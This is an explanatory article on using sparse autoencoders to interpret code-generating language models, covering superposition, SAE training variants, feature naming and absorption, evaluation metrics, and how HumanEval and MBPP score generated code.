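# Sparse autoencoder feature analysis of code generation in language models

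## Code models, their internal activations and the idea of a feature

Sparse autoencoder feature analysis is a method for studying how language models work internally. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a short list of active "features". Ideally, a person can name what each feature represents, such as a Python loop, a mention of a bridge or a mistake in a program. Code is well suited to this method because researchers can run finished programs against functional tests, which check that a program returns the required output for a given input. Researchers can then compare the features with an objective result.

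### How a language model writes a program

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, a bracket or an indentation. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a function is generated one token per run. If the software always takes the most probable token (temperature 0), the same prompt should give the same program every time. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, the programs differ, and some may pass tests that others fail.

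*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes one such run in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes every position separately. For instance, when the model continues `return left +`, attention can bring in the name of the other argument from the function's first line. After the last layer, a final step converts each vector into probabilities for the next token.

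The running vector for each token is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

A residual activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, so a 200-token prompt produces 5,200 residual activations, and researchers have to choose which ones to study. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) gave this model a task description, three test cases and the line `# Solution:`, and took the activation at the last token before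 the answer. They reasoned that information about the whole question has collected there.

The choice of layer also matters. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) compares the layers of several code models. In CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, simple classifiers recovered a program's meaning best at 50 to 60% of the model's depth, but they could identify its programming language from almost any layer.

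Looking at single numbers in the stream reveals little. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it without changing the model's behavior, so no single position in the vector has special status. If the stream has interpretable parts, they are more likely to be directions in the space than individual numbers.

### Concepts as directions, and more concepts than dimensions

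The claim that concepts correspond to directions in activation space goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known illustration comes from word vectors, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands close to "queen". In general form, an activation x is a weighted sum

x ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

in which aᵢ is the direction for concept i and zᵢ is how strongly that concept is present. The rule that decides whether a concept is present can be as complicated as one likes. Only the step from concepts to activation has to be linear.

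*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all the concepts that a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B provide counterexamples to the strong form because they represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak form is hard to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of this kind is testable only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the concept and the dataset.

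A model trained on moves in the board game Othello is a good example of why the definition matters. Linear classifiers trained to detect black and white stones on the board reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers redefined the labels as "my stone" and "your stone", accuracy rose to 99%. The same caution applies to code, where "contains a typo", "raises an exception" and "fails its tests" are three different labels.

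The second claim, called superposition, is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because these directions slightly overlap, the concepts interfere with each other. If all directions have length 1, measuring concept i by taking the dot product of the activation with aᵢ gives zᵢ plus a contribution from every other active concept, in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with aᵢ. The resulting error stays small if only a few concepts are active at a time.

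Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed small networks doing this. They gave a network five input properties to store in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a property with strength 1 also registers as about 0.31 on each neighbour, which is tolerable if the neighbours are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues found it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

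Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that, when at most k of m concepts are active at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to store every concept linearly and read each one back with a linear measurement. Because the bound is logarithmic in m, the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If non-linear methods of reading are allowed, only about k log(m/k) dimensions are necessary, so a concept can be stored as a direction even when a linear classifier cannot detect it. The proof also allows the direction that represents a concept to differ from the direction that best detects it. This matters when interpreting experiments in which a direction detects a concept well but steers the model poorly.

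Superposition would explain why single neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, are so hard to interpret. If a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one concept. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. The paper gives an example with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive inputs, where the network predicts better if the neuron fires for two of the inputs than if it fires for one.

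An SAE is meant to undo the packing by learning a large dictionary of directions and rebuilding each activation from a few of them. A feature is one unit of that dictionary. It has an activation strength on each token and a feature direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when active. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given feature matches a concept that the model itself uses.

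### The code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic made an early and much-cited attempt to settle it for code. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. In the smallest SAE, with about a million features, they found one that responded to errors in code.

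They started with a short Python function that adds `left` and `right` but misspells the second name as `rihgt`. The feature fired almost continuously from the misspelling on. It also fired on the same bug in C and in Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence about street directions, so it does not detect typos in general. Nor is it limited to typos in code, since it fired on a division by zero and on a call to repeat a string minus one times. Other texts that activated it included array overflows, writes to a null pointer and programs that exit with an error code. They did not claim that the feature covers all errors, and suspected that many other features represent different kinds of errors.

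Next they clamped the feature, holding its activation at a chosen value while the model ran. With the feature at three times its normal maximum, the model responded to a correct addition function with an error message that Python cannot add two integers. At minus five times the maximum, it responded to the misspelled function with 3, the answer the code would have given without the bug. When they added one more Python input prompt (`>>>`) to the end of the text, the model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected. They called this last result delicate because it depended on details of the prompt.

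This is decent evidence that the feature has something to do with errors and that the model's output depends on it, but it is weak evidence about writing code. It comes from a few hand-picked prompts, with no success rates. In two of the three interventions, the model predicted what a Python interpreter would print, and it wrote a program only in the third. The feature also responded to errors already visible in the text, which is different from signalling that code not yet written will fail.

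*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes, objects to naming features after the examples that activate them most strongly, arguing that Anthropic's "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues also found that features become less specific at weaker activations.

### Presence, prediction and intervention

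Later work on code has had to separate three questions that the Claude experiments combined: whether the information is present in the activations, whether a feature predicts an outcome such as failed tests, and whether changing the feature changes the outcome.

Researchers usually test whether information is present in a model's activations by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from the activations. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and compares it with a threshold. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reviews probing studies of code models. In one, Troshin and Chirkova found that code models encode syntax and identifiers well but capture little about whether two programs compute the same thing. In another, Jin and Rinard recovered current and future execution states from a model trained on programs in Karel,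 a small language for moving a robot around a grid.

A model's activations can contain information that does not affect its output. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer identified the correct value in 74% of the trials where the model had answered incorrectly, 37 times the chance rate.

Showing that a model's activations predict a later outcome takes more evidence than showing that information is present in them, because simpler signals may predict the outcome just as well. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained a probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and found a signal for whether the code would be correct. Longer prompts may describe harder tasks, so a probe could appear to detect correctness while only measuring prompt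 length. Most of the signal remained after Di Cicco removed the effect of prompt length.

Neither result shows what happens when someone edits the activation. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this outside code, on a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B Instruct. They ranked SAE features by how closely each aligns with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer is to each. The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing randomly chosen ones flipped 1%. The random features serve as control features, showing how much any disturbance of that size would change the answers.

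Changing a model's answers does not necessarily make them more accurate. In a run on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from true to false and 4 from false to true, but accuracy did not improve. An experiment on code therefore has to count the programs that an intervention repairs separately from the ones it breaks.

### Measuring a prediction

Suppose a model has written ten programs, seven of which fail their tests. Someone wants to use a feature as an alarm for failure that goes off when the feature's activation is above 5. These numbers are invented.

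| Program | Feature activation | Test result | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.1 | fail | yes |
| B | 8.0 | fail | yes |
| C | 7.4 | pass | yes |
| D | 6.2 | fail | yes |
| E | 5.5 | fail | yes |
| F | 4.8 | pass | no |
| G | 3.9 | fail | no |
| H | 2.7 | fail | no |
| I | 1.6 | fail | no |
| J | 0.4 | pass | no |

The base rate is the share of examples that carry the label of interest. Here that label is failure, and 7 out of 10 programs fail, so the base rate is 0.70. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Five programs set off the alarm and four of them fail, so precision is 0.80. Recall is the share of failures that the alarm catches, which is 4 out of 7, or 0.57. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here.

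An alarm that ignores the feature and flags every program has a precision equal to the base rate, 0.70, and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 0.82, higher than that of the feature-based alarm, even though it does nothing to distinguish failing programs from passing ones. If the task is instead to flag programs that pass, with a base rate of 0.30, flagging everything gives an F1 of only 0.46. An F1 score therefore means little without the base rate and the score from flagging everything.

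AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failing program has a higher activation than a randomly chosen passing one. The table contains 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one failing and one passing program, and the failing program has the higher activation in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 0.62. Flagging every program is equivalent to giving them all the same score. Ties count as half, so this gives an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance.

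F1 and AUROC can also give different impressions of a feature in real results. Tahimic and Cheng report a precision of 0.703, a recall of 0.985 and an F1 of 0.821 for their best error-predicting feature, which makes it look like a strong predictor, but its AUROC is about 0.6.

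## How a sparse autoencoder decomposes a residual activation

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns a residual activation into a long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the residual activation from that list. Precision, recall and AUROC are all computed from the feature activations, so a study of code can only find what the encoder captures.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

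Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe the SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, which are also the ones that Tahimic and Cheng used. They write the two steps as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

In the first line, x is the residual activation, a list of n numbers. The matrix W_enc has one row for each of the M features, where M is much larger than n, and b_enc holds one constant per feature. W_enc and b_enc are used to compute a score for each feature from x. The function σ sets most of the scores to zero, and the result is f(x), the list of M feature activations.

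In the second line, each column of W_dec is a feature direction dᵢ, b_dec is a constant vector that the decoder adds, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The line expands to x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + … + f_M d_M. Apart from b_dec, this is the weighted sum of concepts from the linear representation hypothesis, with directions learned in training.

A feature has two separate sets of weights. Its encoder row determines when it fires, and its decoder column determines what it adds to the reconstruction.

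The training text carries no labels for loops, errors or anything else. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over billions of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. In the second term, S measures how far the list of features is from sparse, and λ sets its weight. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without the second term, an SAE could reproduce its input without separating it into meaningful parts.

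### Three ways to keep the list short

Early SAEs used a ReLU for σ, which replaces negative scores with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Many small positive scores remain, so training adds an L1 penalty on S, the sum of all the feature activations. Templeton and colleagues used ReLU SAEs to find their code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

The L1 penalty is proportional to a feature's activation, so training switches off features that should be inactive but also weakens those that should be active, a side effect called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a related flaw in the ReLU. The encoder can raise a feature's threshold only by subtracting a constant from its score, which also lowers the feature's activation by that constant whenever the score exceeds the threshold.

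TopK drops the penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) keeps the k largest scores for each token, sets the rest to zero and trains on the reconstruction error alone. The researcher chooses the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ to reach it. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses TopK to avoid shrinkage. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of features, whether it is a closing bracket or the name of a complicated function. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead keeps the n × k largest scores across a batch of n tokens, so some tokens can get more features than others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking so that a token's features don't depend on the rest of the batch.

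JumpReLU gives every feature its own threshold θᵢ. A score above the threshold passes through unchanged, and a score below it becomes zero. JumpReLU uses the L0 count, the number of active features, as S, so the penalty is the same for a strong feature as for a weak one.

The count of active features makes training difficult because training adjusts each threshold using the slope of the loss, and a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the same features active and the loss unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) instead estimates the slope of the *average* loss from the scores that fall in a narrow window around the threshold. A threshold then rises as long as the borderline activations it cuts off were reducing the reconstruction error by less than λ, the penalty for each active feature.

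JumpReLU reconstructed Gemma 2 9B activations at least as well as TopK and better than the Gated design when all three had the same average number of active features. Five human raters found the features of all three about equally interpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call JumpReLU a mild improvement.

### A worked decomposition

This example uses an invented two-dimensional activation, x = (3, 1), and a dictionary of three features. All the constants in b_enc and b_dec are zero, and each feature's score is the dot product of x and that feature's direction.

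| Feature | Direction | Score | Threshold | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 | 2.8 | 0 |

Only the first feature clears its threshold. The decoder multiplies that feature's direction by 3, so the reconstruction is (3, 0). The error is (3, 1) − (3, 0) = (0, 1), with a squared length of 1. The squared length of x is 9 + 1 = 10, so the SAE has lost a tenth of the squared length.

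TopK with k = 1 gives the same answer here. A ReLU that needs constants of −2, −1.5 and −2.8 to keep the other two features at zero also activates only the first feature, but with a strength of 3 − 2 = 1. Its reconstruction is (1, 0), which loses half the squared length.

The reconstruction would be exact if features 1 and 2 were active at 3 and 1. But under an L0 penalty with weight λ, the loss is 2λ for the exact reconstruction and 1 + λ for the one with the error. For any λ above 1, the loss is therefore lower when feature 2 is inactive, even with a tenth missing from the reconstruction.

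A second exact answer is 2.25 times direction 1 plus 1.25 times direction 3. Both answers use two features, so their L0 counts are equal, but the L1 penalty is lower for the second because its activations add up to 3.5 instead of 4. When feature directions overlap, as 1 and 3 do here, the list of active features depends on both the penalty and the model under study.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

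In the example, the lost part lies exactly along the second feature's direction. Suppose that direction represented "this task has a tricky empty-list case". The information is in the activation with a strength of 1, but its entry in the feature list is 0. A search through the features for a predictor of failed tests would miss it, but a linear probe on x could pick it up. So even if no SAE feature predicts an outcome, the model's activations may still contain information that does.

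The size of the reconstruction error is also a poor guide to its importance. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on several of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with targets of 80 and 160 active features per token. The higher target had little effect on how much of the variation in the activations the SAEs captured, but it did affect how well the model predicted text when the reconstruction replaced the original activation.

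An SAE is usually tested by replacing the original activation with its reconstruction and measuring the model's next-token loss. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a web page on an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, lists a loss of 2.94 for the intact model and 3.05 with the reconstruction, which means the typical probability on the correct next token falls by about a tenth. Removing the activation raises the loss to 12.44. On a scale where 0 matches that loss and 1 matches the intact model's, the SAE scores 0.99.

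Such scores overstate the SAE's quality, because removing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 that scored 98.2% on a scale of this kind. But when GPT-4 ran on the reconstructions, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The reconstruction error varies with the text and the token's position. On Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues found that substituting the reconstruction for the activation did the least harm on formulaic mathematics problems and the most on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. In the residual stream, the error rises quickly over the first few tokens, then more slowly. Reconstruction is therefore relatively poor at the last token of a long prompt with a task description and several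 test cases. A bigger dictionary may not remove all of the error. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues suggesting that part of the error is non-linear and that additional directions would not capture it.

When intervening on a feature, researchers can compute the reconstruction error x − x̂, change the feature, and add the error back. The model then differs from the original only by the intended change. Without that step, the experiment mixes the feature's effect with damage from the reconstruction, and some correct programs may break because of that damage alone.

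### Layer, token and training text

Gao and colleagues put their GPT-4 SAE five sixths of the way through the network because they expected a layer there to contain many features without being too specialized in predicting the next token. Tahimic and Cheng searched all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, after discarding features that fire on more than 2% of a sample of general text. At roughly eight features per dimension, there are more than 400,000 candidates before that filter. With so many candidates, some will separate passing from failing programs by chance, so the selected feature needs testing on programs that weren't used to select it.

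SAE quality also varies by layer, which makes layers harder to compare. In the smallest Qwen3 model, He and colleagues found that SAEs on layers 0 and 1 preserved most of the model's performance, those on layers 2 to 4 preserved much less, and those on deeper layers preserved gradually more. If a feature at layer 3 predicts badly, the model may lack the information there or the SAE may have failed to capture it.

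The choice of token determines what a feature can possibly predict:

- **The last prompt token** gives one activation per prompt, before any code exists. If the model writes ten programs from the same prompt, all ten share that activation. A feature read there can say that a task is likely to go wrong, but it cannot tell the passing programs from the failing ones.
- **Each generated token** allows a feature to respond to the code itself, as the Claude feature responded to `rihgt`. But the test result belongs to the whole program, and most tokens in a failing program are fine. A longer program also has more tokens on which a feature might fire, so the maximum over all tokens partly measures length.
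- **An average over tokens** removes much of the dependence on length but dilutes brief signals. A feature that fires at 10 on one token out of 200 averages 0.05.

Averaging activations before encoding them can give a different result from encoding them first and averaging the feature values. Take the activation (3, 1) from the worked example and a second one of (0, 0). If each is encoded separately, the first feature has values of 3 and 0, which average 1.5. If the activations are averaged first, the result is (1.5, 0.5), no score reaches its threshold and no feature fires. Researchers therefore have to state which order they used. When looking for features of refusal, He and colleagues avoided a single average by recording separately how often each feature fired across the tokens of the model's response and how strongly it fired when active.

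An SAE learns features that reduce its average error over the training text, and a pattern that is rare in that text contributes little to the average. The Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on the same mix of text as the first Gemma models, a mix that Lieberum and colleagues describe as mostly English. The Qwen3 SAEs were trained on educational web pages. Although neither dataset is a code corpus, both sets of SAEs probably have features for common code patterns such as import statements, but they may not have one for an off-by-one error in a loop.

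Transferring an SAE from a base model to its chat version seems to be less of a problem. SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B raised the chat version's loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat version did.

### Giving a feature a meaning

Training produces numbered features without names, and researchers have three main ways of naming them.

The most common way to interpret a feature is to run a large body of text through the model and read the passages where the feature fires most strongly. If they all concern watermelons, it is a watermelon feature. This shows when the feature fires, but Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that it doesn't show what changes in the model's computation when the feature is on, which is usually more interesting for code.

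Top passages also don't show which similar passages fail to activate the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such failures in a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages that activate it and asked for ten new ones with the same properties. Of 1,347 features that had looked clearly interpretable, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. Poorly generated passages don't explain these failures, since blinded human judges rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

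That is only 6% of the interpretable features, so most names remain accurate on similar text. But the test excluded nearly four fifths of the sampled features, mainly because they fired too rarely or needed more context than a short snippet provides. A feature for a subtle property of a program could easily be excluded for both reasons. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew.

A second method, which requires no text, is to multiply a feature's direction by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores. This gives one number per token in the vocabulary, and the highest numbers show which tokens the feature promotes. Liu and Deng found that only 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B are tied to a coherent group of tokens, though these percentages depend on the cutoffs they chose. The share is lowest in the middle layers. As expected, in 88 to 100%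 of pairs, switching off a feature that met their criteria changed the score of its top token more than switching off a comparable feature that failed them.

Tahimic and Cheng's work shows how a feature's promoted tokens can be misread. Their best failure-predicting feature promotes `None` in several spellings, and from this they concluded that it detects null values and other anomalies. But the promoted tokens show what the feature adds to the output, not what activates it. These are closer in Gemma 2 than in many models, because the model uses the same token vectors for input and output and the SAEs' encoder and decoder weights largely align, but the inference still needs checking against text that activates the feature. They also took the foreign-language tokens on the list as a sign that the feature mixes concepts, although one of them, なし, is Japanese for "none".

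Another of Tahimic and Cheng's features promotes spaces, tabs and comment marks, which suggests that it controls formatting. When they added its direction during generation, some programs that had failed now had real bug fixes and working algorithms. They concluded that interventions are more informative than promoted tokens alone. Promoted tokens reflect only a direction's immediate effect on the output, and this feature is at layer 16, so nine more layers process whatever it adds.

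The third method uses a language model to describe each feature. Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave Gemini Flash passages marked with a feature's activations, on a scale from 0 to 10, and asked it to describe the feature. Gemini Flash then predicted the activations from the description, and the correlation between predicted and actual values became the description's score. The predictions were for the same passages used to write the description, which makes the test easier than one on new text. Even the features of an SAE with random weights scored above zero on average, though well below those of trained SAEs. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) makes a stronger claim in its title.

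Automatic descriptions tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" scores well because it covers every case where the feature fires, and the score is hardly reduced by the many uses of "stop" where the feature doesn't fire. Tian and colleagues had the same problem when generating texts to activate a feature. In their early trials, adding automatic descriptions to the instructions made the texts *less* likely to activate it.

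### Splitting, absorption and the number of active features

In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one, which happens often. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a simple case in Gemma 2 2B, where one feature fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". Splitting does little harm if a researcher notices it. For code, it means that "will fail its tests" may have no single feature even if the model represents a dozen specific reasons for failing.

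Absorption is harder to spot. It occurs when a general feature stops firing on some of its own examples because a more specific feature represents the same information there. An SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B has a feature that appears to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on the word "short". A feature for "short" fires instead. That feature's direction contains a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so the two contribute about the same amount. When Chanin and colleagues removed that component, switching off the "short" feature no longer had much effect on the model's spelling answer.

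The sparsity penalty causes this. "Short" always starts with S, so representing the word and its first letter separately would require two active features. If the direction for "short" already includes the S component, one feature gives the same reconstruction with a lower sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four synthetic features. When all four fired independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When they changed the data so that the second appeared only together with the first, the SAE's first feature stopped firing whenever the second was present.

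They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in those with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. A general "error in this code" feature could likewise fail to activate on divisions by zero if the SAE also has a "division by zero" feature, and an alarm built on the general feature would miss those errors. Google DeepMind trained its newer SAEs, for Gemma 3, with the Matryoshka method, in which progressively larger parts of the dictionary each have to reconstruct the activation on their own. According to its *Gemma Scope* page, this helps the SAEs find more useful concepts and resolves flaws, but the page gives no figures.

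A short list of active features is easier to read, but an SAE can learn the wrong features if the list is too short. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this with artificial activations built from 50 known features, of which 11 were active at a time on average. An SAE with an average of 11 active features recovered all 50. An SAE limited to 5 active features blended those that tend to occur together and subtracted those that tend not to. Its reconstruction error was 2.73, against 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions and the same limit. Training therefore favors incorrect features when the limit is too low, and good reconstruction at a given sparsity does not show that the features are right.

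In Gemma 2 2B, they found that small groups of features worked best as classifiers when around 200 were active per token, while many public SAEs have fewer than 100. The earlier spelling experiments on the same model suggested lower numbers, about 25 to 50 active features in the first half of the layers and 50 to 100 in the second. The two results come from different SAEs and different tests. The spelling experiments scored one feature at a time, and splitting lowers a single feature's score more than a group's. Chanin and colleagues also warned against inferring an optimum from their curves. Probably no single number is correct for all purposes, but a value far below 100 looks risky if a study depends on a feature representing one concept.

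The number of active features also affects which errors a feature makes. In the spelling task, features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active features, and the reverse in SAEs with many. Two studies of the same concept in the same layer of the same model could therefore report quite different failure detectors, one that misses most failures and one that flags too many programs, only because their SAEs allow different numbers of active features.

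## How generated code is scored with functional tests

The settings of an SAE affect which failing programs its features detect. Separate software determines which programs count as failing by prompting the model, extracting its code and running the tests. An error in that software can change a program's label without any change inside the model.

### One task from prompt to label

HumanEval is a set of Python tasks that OpenAI released in 2021. Task 136 requires a function that takes a list of integers and returns the largest negative integer and the smallest positive one, with `None` in place of a missing number. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) shows how Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, failed this task.

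The prompt is the beginning of a Python file. It contains the function's first line and a docstring, which is text that describes the function, here with three examples. The model writes the rest, but it may not stop when the function ends. When Cassano and colleagues gave another code model, InCoder, the first line of a function called `mean`, it wrote that function, then others for the variance, the standard deviation and several more.

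The software therefore needs a rule for where to cut the output. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Codex and HumanEval, cut it at the first unindented line that begins with `def`, `class`, `if`, `print` or `#`. Chat models usually surround their code with explanations, so the software also has to find the code in their answers.

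The test harness then joins the prompt, the completion and the tests into one program and runs it in a sandbox, because generated code could delete files or contact other machines. Chen and colleagues used gVisor, which puts an emulated system between the program and the real machine, and blocked outside network connections with a firewall. *Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) used a simpler setup on a laptop, where a script wrote the program to a temporary file, ran it as a separate process for at most ten seconds and recorded any error message.

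Codex's program for task 136 sorts the numbers into a negative and a positive list and replaces either list with `None` if it is empty. It then takes the maximum of the negative list and the minimum of the positive list. For [1, 3, 4, 5, 6, −2] this correctly gives (−2, 1). For [2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7] the negative list is empty, so the program calls `max(None)` and crashes. Failing one of the task's twelve tests is enough for the label "fail". The label doesn't record that the program was nearly right, or that it crashed instead of returning a wrong answer.

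Comparing a program's text with a reference solution is a poor way to judge whether the program is correct, although it avoids running the code. Chen and colleagues scored Codex's programs with BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, and the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

### The main benchmarks

| Benchmark | Tasks | Average tests per task | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|
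| HumanEval | 164 | 7.7 | Complete a function from its docstring |
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 764 | Same as HumanEval |
| MBPP | 974 (427 in the cleaned version) | 3 | Write a function from a one-sentence description |
| MBPP+ | 378 | 105 | Same as MBPP |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | 5.6 | Combine calls to Python libraries |
| LiveCodeBench | 511 in May 2024 | 17 | Solve a programming-contest problem |

OpenAI's researchers wrote the HumanEval tasks by hand because Codex had trained on much of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many published problems. The tasks vary a lot in difficulty. For three of them, the chance that a single program generated by Codex would pass was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

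MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) comes from Google. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), Austin, Odena and colleagues describe asking crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python to write a short problem statement, a solution and three test cases for each problem. Half of the solutions have five lines or fewer. The researchers then checked and edited a subset by hand. They report 426 tasks in this subset, but later work uses 427.

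Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built EvalPlus to enlarge such test sets automatically and used it to extend HumanEval into HumanEval+. For each task, EvalPlus gave ChatGPT the reference solution and prompted it for about 30 difficult inputs. It then altered these at random, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce about 1,000 more. EvalPlus runs the reference solution and the generated program on every input and compares the outputs, so no one has to write the expected outputs by hand. This requires correct reference solutions, and Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164. One, a date checker, rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets. For MBPP, *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) lists 378 tasks with an average of 105 EvalPlus tests each.

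As *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) points out, the last two benchmarks have harder tasks, which involve using existing libraries in BigCodeBench and writing self-contained algorithms in LiveCodeBench. The BigCodeBench tasks involve 723 different function calls from 139 libraries, according to *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025). For *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces and recorded their release dates. They left out problems with more than one correct answer, since a test that expects one particular output would reject the other correct answers.

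### Why feature studies still use HumanEval and MBPP

HumanEval and MBPP are too easy to separate the strongest models of 2026. GPT-4 already solved 88.4% of HumanEval in 2023, with one attempt per task. Small models have improved a lot too. McAndrews ran models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on a laptop and let some of them repair their code after seeing the error message. Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, without repairs, solved 81.5% of HumanEval and 69.2% of the cleaned MBPP, and Llama 3.2 3B solved 46.7% and 59.9%. Each of the 427 MBPP tasks was solved by at least one setup in at least one run, though the best setup averaged only 71.9%. No setup solved any of the seven hardest HumanEval tasks.

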